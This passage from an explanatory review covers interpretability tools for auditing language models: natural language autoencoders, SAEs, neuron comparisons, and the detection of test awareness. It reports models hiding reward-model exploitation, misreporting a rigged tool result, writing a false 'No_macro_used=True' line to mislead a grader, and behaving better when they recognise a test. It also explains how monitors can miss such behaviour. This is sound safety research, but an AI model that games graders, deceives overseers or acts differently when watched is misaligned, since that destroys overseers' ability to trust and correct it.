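The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer uses reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of separate words, and no gradient can flow back through them. It generates several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more likely.

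Minimizing the reconstruction loss L doesn't require the text to be readable or related to the activation's meaning. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. Copies of the original model also start out badly because they were never trained to process a middle-layer activation as if it were a word.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes short summaries of what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next token. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations at the end of the snippets, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. Later training penalizes the verbalizer for straying from this style.

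They report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, for instance, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start alone typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The text for a single activation can run to about 500 tokens, so explaining every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than around ten thousand tokens.

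### Rabbit to mouse

The reconstructor also lets researchers edit an activation by editing English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's text at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. In that text, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese", and "habit" to "house". Then they ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation.

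This worked about half the time. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and lines ended in "mouse" or "house" about equally often, but some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the vector might simply have made that word more likely everywhere.

Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steering with the difference made odd answers much more common, although the edit didn't mention any particular answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text had captured what the model believed about its situation.

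Šekrst and Geld (2026) suggest a weaker reading in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model might respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. That would show that the activation affects the choice, but not whether the activation is a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency to produce certain outputs. The effect also depends on small details of the set-up, and the model's preference for even numbers didn't replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

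### Names that aren't in the text

NLA explanations often contain confabulations, which are plausible but false statements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a text about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but it gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

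Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in the NLA for Opus 4.6. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about particular names or quotations, and even false claims were usually related to the subject. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read NLA text mainly for its themes and recurring claims.

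The reconstructor can help check a claim, but only a little. Deleting a true claim from an explanation usually damages the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. This difference appears in averages but is too noisy to determine whether any particular claim is true.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as the Claude NLAs were trained, even though false claims contribute less to the reconstruction than true ones. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, 76 to 93 percent of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text.

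That figure may overstate the errors, because a claim counts as unsupported if the text doesn't state or imply it, so a correct statement about what the model expects to come next could count against the NLA. The invented names are plainly wrong, though. Most of the unsupported or contradicted claims seem to date from the warm start. They made up 78 to 84 percent of the retrained NLAs' claims by the end, and training after the warm start had added at most about 11 points. A model that could see the text and quote details from it wrote the warm-start summaries. A verbalizer that learns to write in the same detailed style from a single activation will probably have to guess at the details.

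Explanations with many false claims can still be informative. Another model, given only the text from one of these released NLAs, could pick the true continuation of a passage out of ten candidates 97 to 99 percent of the time.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final phase after the usual training, in which a judge with access to the original text rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate, but the NLA got worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, which makes it easier to avoid false claims.

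### Does a good reconstruction show that an explanation is true?

Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows that NLA text contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that the text describes the activation correctly. A false description can still pick out the right thing. For example, a waiter can take the bill to "the doctor by the window" even if she is a dentist.

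No reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth about what an activation represents. Denamganaï (2026) proves a version of this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose that a verbalizer swaps the words "mouse" and "rabbit" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. The reconstructions and their scores stay the same, but a person reading the text will be wrong about which animal the activation represents. The same argument works for any consistent relabelling of texts.

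The proof shows that such a private language is possible, but not that real NLAs have one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. If the reconstructor relied on a code in the exact wording, its performance should have collapsed, but it dropped only slightly. A code based on spelling or word order is therefore unlikely. These tests might not detect a pair of models that consistently used words for mice to mean rabbits, because a good French translation would still refer to mice.

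Denamganaï tested the explanations by giving them to a reconstructor from another model family. For Qwen2.5-7B's NLA, this outside reconstructor did as well as the original at distinguishing true accounts of a conversation from false ones. For Gemma-3-12B's, the original did better when the accounts were not reworded, which suggests that it shares some private conventions with the model that writes the explanations.

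An NLA can also reconstruct activations well while explaining them badly. Denamganaï describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner warm-started an NLA on implausible explanations. It reached an FVE of 0.68, close to a normal NLA's 0.70, but a judge considered only 0.7 percent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 percent for the normal one. Much of the plausibility of an NLA's text may therefore come from the warm start rather than from training to reconstruct activations.

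Conversely, a true statement can earn no reward. Lek and colleagues imagine an activation that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). If it points right, the explanation "horizontal" is true and rules out half of the possibilities. A reconstructor that then guesses (1, 0) has a squared error of 0 if the activation points right and 4 if it points left, for an average of 2. With no explanation, the same guess has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The explanation doesn't reduce the average error because right and left average to (0, 0), just as all four directions do.

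Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" shows which one it was, so it is rewarded. On three open models, this lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78–84 percent to 61–73 percent, still a majority, while the text remained similarly useful. Flow-NLA doesn't reward truth directly either.

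Longer training can make explanations less useful while reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on several tests all rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the explanations got worse at naming the technique a model might be using to solve a maths problem and at revealing when a book was written, although the reconstruction score kept rising. Perhaps other details, such as phrases copied from the text, were more helpful for reconstructing the activation.

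### What explanations add to the text

If an NLA only describes the input, anyone who has the input doesn't need it. Denamganaï points out that the explanation can't contain more information about the conversation than the transcript does, because the explanation comes from the activation, which comes from the transcript.

How much information survives these steps depends on how detailed it is. Denamganaï wrote a true account of each of 189 conversations, plus up to eight altered versions that changed one or two claims, and tested how well different methods ranked them. A score of 0 means the ranking was no better than one based on unrelated evidence, and 100 means it was perfect. A language model given the transcript scored 92 to 100. Given the NLA's text instead, it scored 12 for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 for Gemma-3-12B. Using an activation oracle's answers gave a score of 19, and using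 the logit lens gave at most 7. The NLA did much better when the alternatives came from other conversations. In that test, methods that used the NLA's text or the activation scored 58 to 74 for Qwen.

The test is harsh, since a single activation may not hold every detail of a conversation. But it covers the distinction readers usually care about, which is between two plausible accounts.

An explanation may still reveal something that the model's own answers don't. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer the age group of a blogger, the period of a book, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried for each question, Qwen answered more accurately from a few NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Evidently, the model represents these properties, probably because they help to predict the next word,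 but isn't good at reporting them when asked.

This is consistent with the limit, because the text already contained the information. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, inferred all three properties far better than Qwen by reading the text alone. An NLA is therefore most useful here when no stronger model is available to read the text, as is normally the case for the most capable models.

Facts about the model's own processing are different because the transcript may not reveal them. Denamganaï added a hint to multiple-choice questions and reran each question without it to test whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA's explanations never mentioned the hint, and monitors reading them recovered little about its effect.

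Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. A square marked the correct option in 30 questions and a wrong option in the last. After the first 100 rounds of training, the NLA got no better at revealing whether the mark had misled the model. Letting it read many layers instead of one did not help either. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against this, at least for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, because it showed that the activations contained the information that the explanations had left out.

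## Can these methods audit what a model knows, wants or hides?

A model's transcript may not show whether a hint changed its answer. Developers worry more about other facts it may not show, such as whether the model has picked up an aim that nobody intended, or behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Researchers investigate such questions by auditing the model, which means using its internals along with its outputs to judge whether it has a belief or an aim that the outputs don't show.

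Suppose a chat model recommends one brand of dog food suspiciously often and denies having a favourite. It is easy to show that the model knows of the brand. To show that it aims to promote the brand, an auditor has to find something inside the model that causes the recommendations and predicts new ones, for instance in a conversation about moving house with a dog. It is even harder to show that the model is hiding this aim, because a model can describe itself falsely without concealing anything, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained how it adds numbers.

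Auditors have so far got much of their evidence from the reasoning that models write before they answer. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Forty-seven bad habits

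To test an audit, researchers need a model with a hidden behaviour or aim that they already know about. Marks and colleagues trained such a model in 2025 for an auditing game, in which investigators try to find the hidden behaviour or aim.

The secret involves reward models, networks that score a chat model's answers during training in place of human raters. A chat model can learn to exploit their mistakes. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on texts that included made-up documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate in them, but others could hurt people, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

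An auditor who notices the model adding chocolate to an omelette has found only a symptom. To win, the auditor has to discover that the model's odd habits all come from exploiting flaws it has learned about in reward models.

Bricken and colleagues later had AI agents play the auditor. The agents could win with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on data that included the made-up documents, but failed with one trained without them. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly by helping the agents search for incriminating texts. That would be little help with a real model, whose bad behaviour might come from very rare documents or from no particular document.

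Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game in May 2026 with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into text. They trained the NLA and a new SAE only on generic data. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the game. The agent could prompt the target model and, depending on the run, use the NLA, the SAE or a search of the training data. Another Claude model graded the final reports, using a rubric that the researchers had adjusted until the model's grades matched their own on 22 reports.

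Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that agents with the NLA but no access to the training data found the root cause in 12 to 15 percent of runs. Without the NLA, agents found it in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, ran the NLA over the answer, and found text about "known reward model biases". The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the game. It had features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but the agents found none for reward-model bias in general.

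The NLA had an advantage over the SAE because it started from copies of the target model, whose weights already contained information about the Oxford paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the NLA drew this information out. Another possibility is that the activation encoded only something like "chocolate in a recipe, oddly", and the NLA supplied the rest from its own weights. They acknowledge that an NLA could in principle infer more than an activation contains. This doesn't affect who wins the game, but it matters if an auditor wants to claim that the target model was representing reward models at that moment.

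The choice of layer also mattered. The NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular habits but never the reward models behind them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used that later depth in their main evaluations, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no earlier research to suggest a better one.

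If runs were independent, an auditor with a 13 percent success rate would have a 75 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, compared with 26 percent at a success rate of 3 percent. But most of the ten reports would be wrong, and the developer would have no answer key to tell which, if any, were right.

Ordinary search worked better when agents could search only the first stage of training data. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once, and the NLA added nothing. Agents with access to all the data did worse because they expected the problem to lie in the later stages and mostly searched there. The NLA improved their results. It didn't significantly increase the number of bad habits that agents found, so its main use was connecting those habits to a common cause.

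Other tools have also found traces of planted aims. The Jacobian lens lists words that an activation makes a model more likely to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to seek high scores from biased reward models. In a model disposed to write malicious code, the words included "secretly" and "trick". Someone who already suspects the answer can pick such words out of a long list more easily.

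### Before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has an earlier version of a model can look for what changed. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model, one trained further on a smaller set of texts, with the same neuron in the original. They did this for models with several kinds of planted behaviour. Some had backdoors, in which a trigger switches on a hidden behaviour. Some showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Others had picked up traits through subliminal learning, as the students did from lists of numbers.

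Shone and Dunlap used the comparison to identify neurons behind the trained behaviour and to build auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. If that holds generally, an auditor can describe a model's neurons once and keep using the descriptions after each round of fine-tuning. The methods also don't require training a second network, so the auditor doesn't have to worry about which documents its training data contained.

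The method needs a version of the model from before the hidden behaviour appeared. A researcher who plants the behaviour can easily keep one. If an aim develops gradually throughout training, the auditor may have no version without it to use for comparison.

Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to train a model to forget dangerous material. Shone and Dunlap also audited what models know, by examining public models that were supposed to have forgotten material related to the cybersecurity section of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the ones that generalised seemed to do so through something like a backdoor. A developer who relied on a low test score would wrongly conclude that such a model no longer had the knowledge.

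The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor who already has good labelled examples of a problem may therefore prefer a classifier.

### An English question and a Russian answer

Nobody knows in advance what, if anything, a released model hides, so auditors have no known answer to compare their findings with. They can still check a finding if it leads them to something they can verify independently.

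The clearest example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on such conversations, its text suggested that the model had concluded the user was not a native English speaker. One message that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but the NLA's text referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

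They then counted references to languages in the NLA's text for five conversations, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, references to the eventual language appeared well before the model began writing in it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. These early references made the researchers suspect faulty training examples, with the prompt translated into English but the reply left in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to guess a user's "real" language from faint clues. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

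This is strong evidence because the NLA could not have created those examples. The audit would still have succeeded if many details in the NLA's text had been wrong, because the researchers used the text only to decide what to look for.

Questions about deception are harder to settle this way. In another test, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A separate method that traces how features influence an output supported this account. It showed that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the question.

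The NLA's text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. That reading is reasonable, but the tracing supports only the part about arithmetic. The lack of earlier references to deception is evidence against a plan only if the NLA would have revealed one.

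In a case that looks worse, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using macros. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Nothing in its output explained why, but the NLA's text described a presumed grader and treated the line as a way to mislead it. The false line is visible in the script without the NLA, which adds only a motive.

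### Models that recognise a test

Developers test models in staged situations rather than wait for a real disaster, but a model that recognises the staging may behave better than it would elsewhere. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how this undermined Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become much better at recognising tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent on these tests, but rose to about 8 percent when researchers subtracted a vector for test awareness from the model's activations. Removing the vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which the Jacobian lens finds during some tests, can also bring out bad behaviour.

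A small experiment on a newer model shows how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The added line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent, but reduced that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and chose a prompt change that had seemed especially informative in earlier work.

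Sometimes a model writes that it suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to detect suspicions that it doesn't write down. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and the test is whether it will use the affair to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail without mentioning any doubt about the situation, but the NLA's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

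To measure this, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated an NLA explanation for each token, and had another model check whether the explanation referred to a test. They marked a transcript as aware if at least one explanation did. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, and their grades matched the checking model's 97 percent of the time.

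With 50 explanations per transcript, a grader that wrongly flagged 3 percent of them would mark 78 percent of transcripts as aware even if none were. The grader's false alarms are much rarer than that in real use. It marked 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code, a programming tool, and both were conversations about designing tests. It marked fewer than 1 percent of transcripts from ordinary use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

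The researchers treated the 4 percent rate from Claude Code as a rough noise level. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA found awareness in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10, no transcript contained a stated suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 16 percent on a test of destructive actions while programming and 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark.

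The 5 percent line is uncertain because two false alarms in 50 transcripts is a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent. A rate of 26 percent on an evaluation is well above that range, but 6 percent is hard to distinguish from noise. The high figure for SWE-bench also may not reflect the kind of suspicion seen in the blackmail test. On some benchmarks, the NLA's text mentions the benchmark by name, and a model can recognise a familiar kind of benchmark question without suspecting that its morals are being tested.

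### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check the NLA against the truth, because there is no record of what Opus 4.6 believed about its situation. Instead, they changed things that should make the model more or less likely to believe it was being tested, and checked whether the NLA's measurements changed in the expected direction.

The comparison with real use was one such check, and the rates were indeed higher in tests. They also steered the model by taking the difference in activations between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a similar prompt that didn't say so, then adding or subtracting this vector at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised the NLA's measure of awareness and subtracting it lowered the measure. This was true even for two exams, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, on which the model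 never said it suspected a test.

They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The NLA's measure was the same or lower on every rewritten evaluation, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

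A tool that responded only to how much a text looks like an exam would pass two of these checks, because exams look different from ordinary use and the rewriting makes them look less like exams. Steering is more informative because it doesn't change the prompt. But it inserts a direction for test awareness into the activations, so it mostly shows that the NLA can read that direction when it is there. Together the checks make it likely that the NLA picks up something related to test awareness, but they don't show that its percentages are probabilities. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a measurement of 20 percent doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test a fifth of the time.

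A simpler approach would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. The researchers prefer the NLA because a model that sees the whole conversation could notice clues it had missed while answering, and because a deceptive model might lie. They acknowledge that a linear probe might work as well.

The blackmail test also showed that the NLA can miss awareness the model has put in writing. It was the only evaluation on which the model voiced suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and the NLA found less awareness than the model had written down. This is partly because the researchers read only 50 tokens from responses that ran to thousands. If 30 tokens in a 3,000-token response express suspicion, a random sample of 50 will miss all 30 about 60 percent of the time.

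Sampling can't fully account for this, however, because the NLA's explanations didn't mention the suspicion even at tokens right next to where the model wrote it. If the tool can miss a suspicion that the model is expressing, it can presumably also miss one that the model never expresses.

Anthropic has since used a different measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the results for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the tools' readings connect awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score on 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. These figures aren't comparable with the NLA's percentages, which didn't depend on a link to a choice.

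cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without one, a reader can't correct the test results. The subtraction experiment on Sonnet 4.5 gave at least a rough correction, from 0 to 8 percent, though steering can have side effects that change behaviour for other reasons.

### One aware transcript in a thousand

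Finding a suspicious representation is much easier than showing that a model has none, because the tool may not be able to read one that is there. An SAE might have no feature for it, and an NLA reads a single layer, which could be the wrong one. Some information may also be in a form that the model can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor whose trigger the model can't state, although other methods can detect it. In that case, an NLA might write fluently about other things and leave out the trigger.

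Even when the tool reads the right place, an auditor may not notice that a feature labelled "fiction" also responds to staged tests.

These problems are worse when the behaviour is rare, because even a fairly accurate detector will then produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a model suspects it is being tested in 1 of every 1,000 transcripts, and that a detector flags half of these but also wrongly flags 4 percent of the rest. Among 100,000 transcripts, it would flag 50 of the 100 real cases and 3,996 of the other 99,900 transcripts. Only 50 of the 4,046 flagged transcripts, or about 1.2 percent, would be real cases, so a person would have to read about 81 of them to find one.

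The same detector does much better when awareness is common:

| Share of transcripts that are aware | Caught, per 100,000 | False alarms, per 100,000 | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 3,996 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 500 | 3,960 | 11% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 3,200 | 76% |

These numbers are invented, except the 4 percent, which matches the rate on Claude Code. The example shows why a tool can help compare evaluations, where awareness may be frequent, but be nearly useless for finding a rare event in everyday use.

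Requiring a second detector to agree with the first would help. If the second had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, the rarest scenario would leave 25 real cases and about 160 false alarms, so 14 percent of alerts would be right. But the second detector would miss half of the real cases that the first caught. Its errors probably wouldn't be independent, either. Both of the flagged Claude Code transcripts were about designing tests, and another detector could easily flag them by mistake too.

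A lack of alerts from the detector is weak evidence in such cases. If the model is aware in 1 of every 1,000 transcripts on average, a detector that catches half of those and never gives a false alarm would still flag nothing in 1,000 transcripts about 61 percent of the time. An auditor would need about 6,000 transcripts without an alert to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. That calculation also requires knowing what share of cases the detector catches, which nobody knows for a real model.

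Compute limits how many NLA explanations auditors can generate. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so 50 per transcript take 25,000 tokens, and 6,000 transcripts take 150 million. SAEs and probes need much less compute, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think they might be practical for monitoring a model throughout its training.

### What should interpretability researchers work on?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of strategy on 1 December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, and was disappointed with its own and others' progress. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and looks for a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem in a current model. It then tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the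 model's written reasoning.

The team's main example is the work on Sonnet 4.5. The vector the researchers subtracted came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on them. Nobody needed to understand in detail how the model recognised a test. The team also thinks the game that Marks and colleagues built is a good proxy task, because an auditor can win it only by understanding something about the model.

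A proxy task can also mislead. The team warns that a lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", but fail on a model that deceives strategically. Tests that use planted aims have a similar weakness, because a model that learned its secret aim from made-up documents may store it more neatly than a model that developed one by itself.

A year later, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team described a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. Its priorities include monitoring activations for problems that don't appear in a model's writing, and tracing unwanted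 behaviour to its causes.

DeepMind's team emphasised how little the ambitious programme had achieved, whereas Lindsey stresses how much Anthropic now needs answers. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so, and they can't wait for a complete theory of its workings.

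Neither team says that reverse-engineering should stop. DeepMind's team calls it "one bet among several", and the difficulty of proving that a model has no hidden aims is a good reason for some researchers to continue it. A vector for test awareness can't reveal an aim that no one has thought to look for. To rule out hidden aims with confidence, an auditor would need something closer to an inventory of everything in the model. In a reply to Goodfire's work, testingthewaters recalls that the researchers who set out the reverse-engineering programme in 2021 hoped it would uncover unknown safety problems and perhaps even anticipate those of models that didn't yet exist.

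Cammarata thinks this programme is far more promising than most of the field had come to believe. If most neurons are readable, researchers can study a network's own parts directly, with AI agents running the experiments. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

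Readable neurons would remove only some of the obstacles that led DeepMind's team to change course. Cammarata directly disputes one of them, superposition. But the team also cited self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when a researcher removes one, and the complexity of agents that take many steps and use outside tools. Identifying what a model's neurons represent is also not the same as identifying its aims. In the auditing game, the SAE had a readable feature for chocolate in recipes, but the agents didn't learn from it why the model kept adding chocolate.

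DeepMind's team proposes judging ambitious reverse-engineering, like everything else, by whether it helps with real tasks. The auditing game would be a fair test. An agent that could read only the target's neurons and their circuits could play it under the same conditions as the agents with the NLA, again without access to the training data, and would have to beat a success rate of 15 percent.
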